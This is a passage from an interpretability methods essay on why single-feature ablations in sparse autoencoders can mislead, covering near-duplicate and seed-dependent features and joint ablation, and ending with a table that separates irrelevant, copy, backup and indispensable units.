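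Usually only one of a concept's sharded features is active at a time, so they aren't backups for each other. Ablating one could have its full effect in that feature's context but leave the same kind of signal intact elsewhere, and a researcher could then mistake part of the concept's role for the whole. When near-duplicates are active together, ablating one leaves the concept partly represented, as *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) points out. The paper recommends reporting how similar each feature is to its nearest neighbour, because some dictionaries have many near-duplicates and others have few.

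Joint ablation therefore matters for features too. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that removing nine selected features together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing similarly active random features left it at 93.6% on average. This doesn't show that each of the nine was necessary. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied a set of GPT-2 features for particular names. Removing a single feature lowered the right name's lead by 0.67 logits on average when that name was the answer, but the paper concludes that the features were "individually contributory but collectively not necessary". Information outside the set presumably made up for the loss.

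The features also depend on the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that changing only the random seed gives partly different features, and that the overlap shrinks as the dictionary grows. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) adds that one autoencoder may split a feature that another keeps whole. A feature might therefore look indispensable in one autoencoder and redundant in another, even though the language model is the same.

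Amplifying a feature avoids some of these problems. *Many Are My Names* (2026) argues for amplification because adding a signal can have a clear effect even if several features carry that signal. But like shifting units towards another gender in BERT, amplification shows what a feature can do without showing how much the model normally relies on it.

### Telling four kinds of unit apart

Probing a unit and ablating it alone can't distinguish an irrelevant unit from a redundant one. Researchers also need to ablate it together with the unit it might duplicate or replace, and to measure how the first unit's contribution to the output changes when the second is removed.

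| | Probe score | Damage when removed alone | Damage when removed with its partner | Contribution after the partner is removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant unit | Low, or high if the network encodes the property without using it | None | No more than from removing the partner alone | Stays at zero |
| Copy | High | Little or none | Large, and more than the two separate losses combined | Unchanged |
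| Dormant backup | High if it already holds the information, otherwise low | None | Large, and more than the two separate losses combined | Rises from about zero |
| Indispensable unit | Usually high, but low if the information is synergistic | Large | At least roughly as large as when removed alone | Usually unchanged |

The table assumes that the replacement values don't do damage of their own and that the researcher has found all the partners. If a unit has two copies and the joint ablation includes only one, the unit will still look irrelevant. Searching by shared activity, as in Llama, suits copies that are active together, while conditional co-ablation suits backups whose main component is already known.
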